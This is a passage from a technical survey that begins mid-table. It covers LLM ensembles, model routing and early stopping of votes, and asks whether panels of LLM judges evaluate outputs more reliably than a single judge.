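| Familiar | 0.3 | 1.3 | 84% | 70.8% | $1.30 |
| Familiar | 0.6 | 2.0 | 56% | 72.1% | $5.08 |
| Familiar | 1.0 | 6.4 | 22% | 75.3% | $28.00 |
| Unfamiliar | 0.3 | 1.4 | 82% | 50.5% | $0.80 |
| Unfamiliar | 0.6 | 2.4 | 37% | 55.3% | $3.01 |
| Unfamiliar | 1.0 | 7.4 | 9% | 63.2% | $85.40 |

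Even with α set to 1, where cost no longer matters, PISA-E called only one model for 22% of the familiar questions. When one model is much better than the rest on a question, adding weaker ones makes the majority less likely to be right.

PISA-E scored slightly higher than the best competing ensembles, which always call the same number of models, and it cost less. On familiar questions, it scored 73.8% at $8.40 per thousand queries with α at 0.75, while the best competitor scored 73.2% at $13.20. On unfamiliar questions, it scored 60.9% at $29.20 with α at 0.85, while the best competitor scored 60.4% at $38.70.

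PISA-E's advantage over choosing a single model was much smaller. Urso and colleagues compared PISA-E with versions that always called the same number of models, using one measure that rewards high scores and low costs. On familiar questions, PISA-E got 39.4, the single-model version 39.1 and the three-model version 38.3. PISA-E's lead over the single-model version was smaller than the typical variation between runs. On unfamiliar questions, the figures were 26.3, 24.5 and 24.0. On RouterBench, the single-model version did better on both kinds of question. Choosing the right model therefore seems to matter more than choosing how many to call, at least when the questions are familiar.

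### Ending a vote early

Voting can stop early without changing the winner once the leading answer is ahead of the runner-up by more than the number of votes still to come. In a vote of nine, five matching answers settle the result. If the first five votes split four to one and the sixth goes to the leader, the remaining three can't change the winner.

*EMS* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tested this rule with nine models on five benchmarks. The system first calls the five models that have most often agreed with the final result on similar questions, then adds the others one by one if needed. It scored 87.0%, the same as the full vote, with an average of 5.8 calls and 44% fewer tokens. On algebra questions, the average delay fell from 26.3 to 14.2 seconds because the system didn't always have to wait for the slowest of the nine models. The early-stopped vote scored 2.2 points higher than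 the best single model, which scored 84.8%, but used about nine times as many tokens.

In the paper's error analysis, early stopping gave wrong answers to seven science questions that the full vote got right. The stopping rule makes this impossible if both methods use the same votes, so the analysis may have used new calls or a looser rule.

A system can save more calls by accepting some risk that further samples would change the answer. *Let's Sample Step by Step* (Aggarwal, Madaan and colleagues, 2023) introduced such a rule for repeated sampling, and *Self-Consistency from Only Two Samples* (2026) describes it in detail. If the two most common answers have v₁ and v₂ votes, the probability that the leader would stay ahead with unlimited sampling is the part of the Beta(v₁ + 1, v₂ + 1) distribution above one half. With a 95% threshold, sampling stops when the vote is 4–0 (a probability of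 96.9%), 6–1 (96.5%) or 8–2 (96.7%). According to *Adaptive Self-Consistency* (2026), later methods stop when the answer becomes stable or set the number of samples by the estimated difficulty of the question.

The 95% is not guaranteed, because the system checks after every answer and each check is another opportunity for an answer to lead by chance. *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (2026) gives a stopping rule that guarantees 95% however often the system checks. The rule needs at least 53 answers, even if they are all the same, so it saves no calls when the limit is a typical 20. It needs more when the vote is close, and halving the gap between the two leading answers' probabilities roughly quadruples the number required.

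A system can decline to answer when the vote is close instead of using up its budget. *BARS* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this on school mathematics problems with a small open model. The method used 22.3% fewer samples than taking eight every time, but declined 18.8% of the questions. On 100 questions, that is about 622 samples instead of 800, with 19 questions unanswered. If each of those went to a stronger model that costs as much as ten samples, the total cost would rise to that of about 810 samples, and the saving would disappear.

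As in any vote over repeated samples, a wrong answer wins if it is the most common, and it ends the sampling as early as a right one would.

### Stopping a discussion

Choosing when to stop is harder when the models receive one another's answers between votes, because further rounds can make the result worse. *Adaptive Consensus in LLM Ensembles via Sequential Evidence Accumulation* (Medina, 2026) proposes DASE, which uses five members, three copies of one model and two of another. In each round after the first, every member receives the previous round's answers and answers again.

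DASE tracks agreement with a score that starts at 0. A round with strong agreement adds 1, and a round with weak agreement subtracts 1. If the score reaches +W, DASE returns the current most common answer. If it reaches −W, DASE returns the most common answer from all rounds and flags it for checking. If W is 2, the shortest discussion takes two rounds, or ten calls.

DASE answered 84.5% of 261 competition mathematics problems correctly, the same as a single call to Claude Opus 4.6. On a slightly larger set, DASE averaged 134 seconds per problem, compared with 22 for Opus. Medina notes that a newer model, Grok 4.1 Fast, reached about 94% on problems from the same competition at half a cent per problem.

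DASE is more useful for deciding which answers to trust. Answers that reached the right wall, a little under half of the total, were correct 98.3% of the time, compared with 72.8% for those that reached the left wall. But Opus could give a similar signal in one call by stating its confidence. Answers it rated at least 97 out of 99 were correct 97.0% of the time, compared with 71.3% for the others. The two signals sorted 37% of the problems differently, so a system might do better using both.

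Adaptive stopping did help DASE itself. With smaller models and W at 8, it solved 65.0% of 300 competition problems in about 57 calls, compared with 59.0% for the same exchange of answers with a fixed 60 calls. The best value of W varied with the type of question and the size of the models. With W at 4, the smaller models solved only 59.3% of the competition problems, but on science questions they scored 70.0% with W at either 4 or 8. In a pilot test, a W of 2 stopped the smaller models too early but worked with the larger ones.

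### Asking disputed questions differently

Repeating a disputed question with the same prompt often produces the same answers. RE-PRESENT, a November 2026 method from Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RE-PRESENT*, changes the list of options instead:

1. Five models answer a multiple-choice question. For each option, the system adds up the logarithms of the probabilities that the models give it.
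2. If at least four models choose the same option, the system returns the option with the highest total.
3. Otherwise, every model answers two new versions of the question, one with only the two leading options and one with all the options in reverse order.
4. The system adds the new results for the two leading options to their totals and returns the winner.

Xiong and colleagues tested this approach with five smaller models and five larger ones on seven benchmarks. The smaller models' answers disagreed enough to require the extra versions on 29% of questions, compared with 17% for the larger models.

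| | Models with 7–9 billion parameters | Models with 14–32 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Best single model for each benchmark | 77.7% | 85.3% |
| Five models, one round | 80.3% | 86.7% |
| Disputed questions repeated unchanged | 80.8% | 87.2% |
| RE-PRESENT | 81.5% | 87.5% |
| RE-PRESENT's extra prompt tokens | 60% | 35% |
| RE-PRESENT's extra generated tokens | 32% | 25% |

The gains over a single round are 1.2 and 0.8 points (1.14 and 0.76 in the paper's text). Repeating the disputed questions unchanged used about as many tokens but gained less. This may be because the new versions of the questions help show which answers were guesses. Among the smaller models' answers to disputed questions, those that stayed the same in both new versions were right 60.5% of the time, compared with 20.3% for those that changed in both.

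The ensemble also beat the best single model, by 3.8 and 2.2 points, but most of that gain came simply from combining five models. The main comparisons do not include calling the best model alone several times. RE-PRESENT works only on multiple-choice questions and, like most of the token-by-token methods, needs access to the models' probabilities.

### When models, prices or queries change

A change in model prices can make a router or cascade a poor choice. The cascade in the earlier example costs 1 + 0.2S units, where S is the strong model's price, so it saves money only while S is above 1.25. If the price fell from 10 units to 1.2, the cascade would cost 1.24 units, and calling the strong model every time would be cheaper. PISA-E and the rule from Dekoninck and colleagues keep quality and cost separate, so an operator can enter a new price without retraining the quality estimates. With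 a cascade like FrugalGPT, the operator has to search for new thresholds.

A change in the queries can raise the cost or lower the accuracy. If harder questions arrive and the cascade sends 50% of them to the strong model instead of 20%, the average cost doubles to 6 units, which the operator will notice on the bill. A drop in accuracy is harder to notice. If the scoring model scores the cheap model's answers to a new kind of question too highly, the cascade returns more wrong answers without sending more queries to the strong model. The operator can check for this by also sending a random 2% of the accepted queries to the strong model and tracking how often the two models' answers differ. In the example, this adds only 0.16 units to the average cost.

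PISA-E fell further behind an oracle that always picks the best single model when the type of question was unfamiliar. With α at 1, the gap in score was 16.5 points on familiar questions and 24.1 on unfamiliar ones. Ranking the models separately for each question also helped less. On the combined measure of score and cost, it beat one fixed ranking by 5.0 points on familiar questions but by only 0.9 on unfamiliar ones, where the fixed ranking did better in two of the four collections.

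Replacing a model causes a similar problem, because a scoring model trained to spot the old model's mistakes may miss the new one's. Li and Li designed a router, StageRoute, that learns about new models while it runs. At each scheduled update, it chooses which models to keep live by assuming each has the highest quality and lowest cost that are plausible given its results so far. A new model has few results, so its assumed quality is high and it gets a trial. As the model answers more queries, the range of plausible values narrows, and StageRoute drops the model if it performs poorly. The method needs a quality score for every answer, which is easy to get when a program can run tests but much harder when users rarely report mistakes.

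## Do several judges evaluate AI output more reliably than one?

Developers often use language models as judges because people are usually too slow and expensive to supply the quality scores that a system like StageRoute needs. They also use these judges to compare models, test products before release and monitor them afterwards.

A judge may score the same answer differently on different calls, and averaging several of its scores reduces this noise. A judge may also have a bias, such as scoring too generously or favoring a certain style. Repeating the call doesn't remove this bias, but a different model may not share it.

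In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026), ten models judged answers to 600 very hard questions by comparing them with the official answers. Accuracy averaged 96.5%, but the models made different kinds of mistakes. On questions where nearly all the judges agreed, GPT-5.5 erred only by rejecting correct answers and Gemini 3.7 Flash only by accepting wrong ones. The answers came from another Gemini model, which may have made Gemini 3.7 Flash more lenient. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) found preferences linked to the judge's model family in all four families it tested, so changing the members of a panel can change which of two answers wins.

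### The original proposal: several small judges

In 2024, most evaluations used one large model, such as GPT-4, as the judge. *Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024) proposed replacing it with PoLL, a panel of smaller models from different families. Across six datasets, the panel did better than a single large judge, showed less bias towards its own members' answers and cost less than a seventh as much.

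This was a good reason to stop relying on one expensive judge, but it doesn't show that a panel beats the best single judge a buyer could find by testing several. Kohli describes PoLL's baseline differently, as the average individual judge, which would be even easier to beat.

*SLMJury* (2026) made the stricter comparison, against the best single judge, using small models that marked answers as right or wrong. The best of ten possible three-judge juries scored 89.61%, compared with 89.55% for that judge, and needed three times as many calls. Debate made the judges less accurate. The best debate scored 87.04%, while the model it used scored 87.81% on its own.

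### Nine judges against the best one

The nine judges in Kohli's study of May 2026 came from seven model families but provided only 2.18 effective votes. In the main task, they read two sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and their most common label counted as correct. People disagreed moderately or strongly on two-thirds of the pairs, so some of the judges' "errors" were reasonable minority opinions.

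The table shows accuracy on four tests of 1,000 items each. Two are sets of these pairs (MNLI and SNLI). The others involve choosing the better explanation for some events (AlphaNLI) and the better of two chatbot answers (RewardBench).

| | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single judge | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% | 95.5% |
| Majority vote of nine | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
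| Vote weighted by accuracy | 72.2% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
| Dawid–Skene method | 70.7% | 77.6% | 89.5% | 92.7% |
| Prediction for independent judges | 94.0% | 91.7% | 96.3% | 99.5% |

The panel matched the best single judge on one test and did worse on three. Kohli chose the best judge using the same items on which it was scored, which slightly favours that judge, but luck can't plausibly explain its 6.5-point lead on SNLI.

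More complex ways of combining the votes closed little of the gap between a plain vote and the prediction for independent judges. The Dawid–Skene method estimates each judge's pattern of mistakes from how the judges agree and disagree, without using correct labels. Its best result was on AlphaNLI, where it closed 0.8 points of the 7.6-point gap, or about 11%. A method that used the correlations between judges closed 21% of the gap on RewardBench but did worse than a plain vote on AlphaNLI.

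Giving all the weight to the best judge, which is also a weighting, would have closed 46% of the gap on SNLI, so Kohli goes too far in concluding that no weighting can overcome the correlation. Weighting by accuracy had almost no effect partly because the weights were similar. A judge that is right 84% of the time gets only 1.2 times the weight of one that is right 70% of the time. The log-odds weights described earlier for questions with three possible answers would raise this ratio to 1.5, although they wouldn't be ideal here either because they assume independent errors.

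On MNLI, removing one judge raised the panel's accuracy in six of nine cases, and removing Gemini 2.5 Pro raised it by 1.3 points. Gemini's errors had a correlation of 0.60 with Claude Sonnet 4.5's, so the two often cast the same wrong vote. In each of the three pairs with the most similar errors, the two judges came from different companies. When Kohli kept only the best judge from each family, the number of effective votes fell from 2.18 to 1.93, because the best judges tended to fail on the same hard items. Asking the judges to reason step by step also made their errors more alike and lowered the panel's accuracy to 69.2%.

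Human judges also share errors, but less than AI judges do. Kohli estimates that ten people would provide between 4.0 and 5.8 effective votes on the three language tasks.

Agreement among the nine judges was still informative. On MNLI, their majority was right on 90.9% of the items on which all nine agreed and on 63.1% of the rest. But nine independent judges of this quality would have an error rate of about 0.02% on the unanimous items, instead of 9.1%.

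In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) found less similar errors in another group of ten judges. The average error correlation was 0.21, which makes the ten worth about 3.5 independent judges. When the panel compares two AI systems, treating its verdicts as independent makes the margin of error due to the judges' mistakes too small by a factor of about 1.7. In up to 28% of the comparisons, one system looked significantly better only because the calculation ignored shared errors. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to measure the shared errors and choose a voting method before judging new data.

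### A right label or the spread of opinion?

People sometimes use a panel of judges to estimate how opinion divides rather than to find one right label. For example, a company may want to know what share of people would find a comment offensive. Suppose 60% of people give a comment label A, 30% label B and 10% label C. If ten judges all choose A, they find the most common label but miss the disagreement. If seven choose A, two B and one C, the majority label is still A, and the split is much closer to the actual division of opinion.

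Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, measure this by comparing the panel with randomly chosen people. They take the difference between the panel's share and the true share for each label, square it and add up the results. In the example, the unanimous panel's error is 0.4² + 0.3² + 0.1² = 0.26. For m random people, the average error is

(1 − 0.6² − 0.3² − 0.1²)/m = 0.54/m

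The unanimous panel is therefore equivalent to 0.54/0.26, or about two people. The divided panel has an error of 0.02, so it is equivalent to 27 people on this item.

Li and colleagues tested 32 judges, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, on the same three language tasks that Kohli used. The first row of the table uses the effective-votes formula from the second section.

| What the number describes | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI |
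|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the right label | 1.97 | 2.23 | 2.00 |
| Estimating the spread of opinion | 2.30 | 3.75 | 3.44 |
| Variety among the judges | 4.24 | 6.46 | 6.50 |

The last row measures how differently the judges depart from human opinion. It replaces the correlation in the effective-votes formula with the average squared similarity between the judges' departures, then converts the result to an equivalent number of people. Squaring makes moderate similarities count for less, which is one reason these numbers are higher. Even judges that are wrong in many different ways can have an average far from human opinion.

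Adding more judges like the existing ones would help very little. Even an unlimited number of them would estimate the spread of opinion only as well as 2.4 to 4.0 people would. On a separate set of 1,000 online comments, a slightly different panel of 32 judges estimated how many readers would call a comment toxic only as well as 1.5 people would.

### Swapping one or two members

Li and colleagues also tested whether choosing members differently could improve a small panel. They started with the five or seven most accurate judges, tried every way of replacing one or two of them, and kept the most accurate panel.

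| Task | Top five judges | After up to two swaps | Top seven judges | After up to two swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 73.3% | 74.3% | 72.2% | 74.5% |
| SNLI | 86.9% | 88.4% | 85.9% | 88.6% |
| AlphaNLI | 93.8% | 94.6% | 93.9% | 94.6% |
| Toxic comments | 68.5% | 69.9% | 68.6% | 69.4% |

They looked instead for the most varied panel that was still more accurate than the original. Accuracy rose by 0.1 to 1.1 points and the measure of variety by 25% to 56%. These panels also estimated the spread of human opinion better in all eight cases. The judges they removed ranked between first and sixth in individual accuracy, and the replacements ranked between 15th and last. This supports the earlier finding by Turkmen and colleagues that a weaker but different model can add more than another strong one.

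The reported gains in accuracy are probably too high. Each search tried between 3,645 and 6,475 panels on 1,000 items, then scored the winner on the same items, so luck could account for much of a gain of one or two points. The searches also compared panels only with other panels, so they don't show whether the improved panel beats the best single judge. A buyer could use the same search but would need to score the chosen panel and the best single judge on new items to find out.

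### Averaging out bias

In October 2026, Vaugrante and Hagendorff tested judges that rate text on a scale. Their ten models rated about 500 sentences for sentiment and another 500 for toxicity. Each model used four rating scales and three prompts of different lengths, for a total of 120 judge designs. Between 10 and 15 people had rated each sentence from 1 to 7. A judge's bias was its average rating, converted to the same 1 to 7 scale, minus the human average. The typical bias was small, at 0.07 points for sentiment and 0.16 for toxicity.

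Groups of three judges that used different models, and could also use different prompts and scales, reduced the average size of the bias by 37.0% for sentiment and 34.6% for toxicity. When all three used the same prompt and scale, the reductions were 27.9% and 18.6%. Adding a fourth or fifth judge helped only a little.

These reductions are relative to the average single judge, and a group can never do worse than the average judge on this measure. Suppose three judges have biases of +0.30, −0.10 and +0.04. The average size of their biases is 0.147, while the group's bias is 0.08 because the negative bias partly cancels the positive ones. That is 45% lower, but still twice the bias of the best judge.

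Bias is also a poor measure of how accurate individual ratings are, because a judge that rates half the sentences too high and half too low can have no bias. For single sentences, the judges were typically off by 0.37 points for sentiment and 0.61 for toxicity.

There are cheaper ways to reduce bias than using several judges. With human ratings for a few hundred texts, a buyer can measure a judge's bias and subtract it from later scores. The choice of scale also matters. Much of the toxicity bias came from a scale from −3 to 3, on which judges rated sentences as too toxic, perhaps because they treated zero as "neutral". Leaving out that scale lowered the average toxicity bias from 0.16 to 0.11, about as much as using groups of three judges. The choice of model mattered most overall, but no model was best with every prompt and scale, so a ranking of judges from one set-up may not hold for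 another.

The prompt can also change how strict a judge is. When the same models marked answers as right or wrong with a short prompt, 81.3% of their errors were wrong answers marked as right. With a long, detailed prompt, that share fell to 52.4%, while accuracy stayed about the same. Lower reasoning effort made almost no difference to either figure. The accuracy figures are somewhat circular, because the study counted a verdict as correct when at least 90% of the judge designs agreed on it.

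### Juries that mark with a rubric

Many evaluations give the judge a rubric, a list of criteria to check one by one. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) tested rubric judging on nine sets of texts that people had already marked. Their jury combined GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash by taking the middle of the three ratings, or the majority verdict for yes-or-no criteria.

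The study compared the jury with the most accurate of four judges, which were the jury's three members and Jev. Jev is a decision model, which gives a probability for each permitted answer instead of writing text.

| Texts | Best single judge | Jury minus best judge | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry answers | 81.0% | −2.8 | −5.4 to −0.1 |
| Health advice | 79.6% | −2.2 | −4.7 to +0.2 |
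| Learners' essays | 29.9% | −12.8 | −14.8 to −10.7 |
| Single chatbot turns | 65.3% | −0.2 | −3.0 to +2.5 |
| Whole chatbot dialogues | 60.5% | −3.1 | −7.4 to +1.7 |
| Assistant replies | 54.4% | −8.0 | −12.1 to −4.0 |
| Long factual answers | 71.5% | −2.0 | −5.1 to +1.1 |
| Chat about set topics | 70.9% | 0.0 | −2.5 to +2.5 |
| Chat between invented characters | 74.6% | −0.7 | −2.7 to +1.3 |

The jury never beat the best single judge, and on three sets it was clearly worse. Rao and Callison-Burch chose the best judge using the same texts on which they compared it with the jury, which favours that judge. But adding Jev to the jury or using more expensive models didn't give the jury a clear win either.

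A jury can be less accurate than a single judge, as the essay results show. Gemini gave the same level as the human raters about 30% of the time, while Luna and DeepSeek did so about 15% of the time and often outvoted it. All of them marked too harshly: people put 36% of the ratings at the top two levels, but no judge in this comparison put more than about 4% there. The human raters may have followed conventions that the rubric didn't state. If so, adding example essays for each level might help more than adding judges.

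Some human labels also reflected the criterion poorly. On the assistant replies, a rule that ignored the text and always gave the same ratings would have matched the human labels 60.0% of the time, more often than the jury or any of its members.

The judges repeated one another's mistakes even though Jev works differently from the others. Rao and Callison-Burch found that on Jev's 84 most confident errors in the rating tasks, the three language models gave the same wrong answer as Jev in 96% of their verdicts. Independent errors would have produced about 50%.

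### Asking one judge several times

Repeated scoring by a single judge looks more promising. *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (Lail and Markham, April 2026) tested it on 1,753 questions from RewardBench 2, each with one good answer and three worse ones. The judge scored every answer from 1 to 10 and succeeded only if the good answer scored higher than the other three. A tie for first place counted as an error.

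The table shows results for three sizes of GPT-5.4. Costs are multiples of what the largest model costs when it scores each answer once.

| Judge | One score | Average of eight | Cost of eight | Eight, with an added criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 71.7% | 81.5% | 5.0 | 83.6% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 64.8% | 79.2% | 1.2 | 81.5% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 52.3% | 71.4% | 0.4 | – |

Eight scores cost only five times as much as one because the provider billed for the prompt once. The first three scores produced about 70% of the gain in accuracy, and smaller models gained more than larger ones. Eight scores from the mini model were 7.5 points more accurate than one score from the largest model and cost 1.2 times as much.

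The added criterion was a single sentence suited to the type of question. For mathematics, for example, it was an instruction to focus on whether the reasoning was valid and the final answer accurate. Adding it cost almost nothing and raised the largest model's accuracy by 3.0 points with one score and by 2.1 with eight. With one score, accuracy rose most on mathematics questions (12 points) and safety questions (3.3 points). Choosing the right sentence requires knowing the type of question in advance.

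The choice of model also mattered. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, reached 84.8% with eight scores and 85.8% with the criterion, the highest result in the study, at 1.3 times the baseline cost. Lail and Markham work for Composo AI. They turned off the models' reasoning, though reasoning might reduce noise in a similar way to repeated scoring.

### How much of the gain is tie-breaking?

With whole-number scores from 1 to 10, two good answers often both get an 8. Averages such as 8.125 and 7.875 rarely tie. The published figures for the largest model imply this breakdown:

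| Method | Right | Tied | Wrong answer chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| One score | 71.7% | 20.4% | 7.9% |
| One score, with the criterion | 74.7% | 17.4% | 7.9% |
| Eight scores | 81.5% | 4.5% | 14.0% |
| Eight scores, with the criterion | 83.6% | 3.2% | 13.2% |

Averaging turned most of the ties into decisions, and more of those decisions were right than wrong. However, the judge also chose a wrong answer more often than before.

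A user who needs one answer can break ties at random for free. If every tie was between the good answer and one other, this would raise accuracy to 81.9% with a single score and 83.8% with eight, so repeated scoring would add about 2 points instead of 9.8. The gain would be larger if many ties involved three or four answers, or only bad ones. A finer scale might prevent many ties without extra calls, and in Vaugrante and Hagendorff's tests, finer scales gave slightly more accurate ratings.

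*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) took majority votes among repeated verdicts from one model and found little gain in accuracy, which tie-breaking may help explain. The small model Qwen3-1.7B was right 46.3% of the time with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five. In its model family, errors in repeated verdicts had a correlation of 0.94 to 0.97, so the extra votes were nearly copies of the first.

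### Passing doubtful cases to a stronger judge

Judges can also form a cascade. *Who judges the judges?* (2026) describes one by Jung and colleagues, which calls a stronger judge whenever the cheaper one's confidence is too low.

Lail and Markham tried to identify wrong judgements from disagreement among the mini model's eight scores, but this worked only slightly better than chance. One version, which used the disagreement to vary the number of calls to the large model, scored 74.9% at 1.6 times the baseline cost. The mini model's eight scores alone reached 79.2% at 1.2 times the baseline cost. Another version rescored only the answers whose mini-model scores disagreed. This seldom changed the winner, which depends on how all four answers compare. Lail and Markham don't recommend any of their versions.

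In the rubric study, escalation worked better as a way to save money. Jev judged all nine sets for about six cents, while Gemini cost 325 times as much. Rao and Callison-Burch kept Jev's confident verdicts and sent the rest to a language model. They chose the confidence threshold on half of the texts and tested it on the other half. On six of the nine sets, a cascade designed to match the best language-model judge cost 16% to 48% as much as that judge and was 0.2 to 1.8 points less accurate.

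Cascades designed for higher accuracy gained at most 1.5 points over the best single judge in the main test, and did worse than that judge on six sets. The judges made similar mistakes, so the cascade rarely kept a correct verdict from Jev that the stronger judge would have got wrong.

### Accepting only unanimous verdicts

When accepting a bad output is much worse than rejecting a good one, a system can require every judge to approve. Ullah and Serwadda (2026), in *Vibe Coding on Trial*, tested this rule on SQL database queries. Six open models each wrote one query for each of 82 tasks, and all six also served as judges. The researchers checked each of the 492 queries by running it on ten test databases and comparing the results with those of a human-written query.

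Some single judges accepted nearly all the correct queries but also more than 60% of the incorrect ones. Requiring two or three judges to agree helped only slightly, as the best of these small juries still accepted almost all the correct queries but could accept more than half of the incorrect ones. Juries of four or five judges accepted few incorrect queries but also rejected many more correct ones.

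An invented example shows why each extra judge helps less. Suppose a system receives 800 good queries and 200 bad ones, and each judge accepts 95% of the good ones and 40% of the bad ones. In the last column, all the judges accept the same 20% of the bad queries, and each judge independently accepts a quarter of the rest.

| Judges who must all approve | Good queries accepted | Bad queries accepted, independent errors | Bad queries accepted, shared errors |
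|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 760 | 80 | 80 |
| 3 | 686 | 13 | 43 |
| 5 | 619 | 2 | 40 |

If a person checks every rejected query, going from one judge to three with shared errors adds about 112 checks and stops about 37 more bad queries, or about three checks per bad query stopped. Going from three judges to five takes about 30 checks for each additional bad query stopped, because the extra judges mostly reject good queries.

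The choice of judges mattered as well as their number. Juries with the two strongest models usually did best. CodeLlama 34B, the weakest of the six at writing queries, couldn't tell its own correct queries from its incorrect ones. Ullah and Serwadda therefore advise testing a jury on queries from the model that will actually write them. They didn't test majority voting. A single judge with stricter instructions might give some of the same protection, since a longer prompt made the judges in Vaugrante and Hagendorff's study stricter.

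A panel can unanimously approve a false statement if all of its judges lack the relevant information. *JuryProbe* (2026) looks for signs that a panel's judges tend to miss the same factual errors, and sends risky approvals to a system that checks them against evidence.

Requiring unanimity also lets one faulty judge block everything, for example by refusing to assess any text about medicine. One faulty judge can also distort an average. If four judges give an answer 7, 7, 7 and 8 and a faulty fifth gives it 1, the mean falls from 7.25 to 6, while the median stays at 7. In *RoPoLL*, Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky show that with standard methods of combining scores, a single faulty judge can shift the result by any amount if the scores have no limit, and they propose a more robust method.
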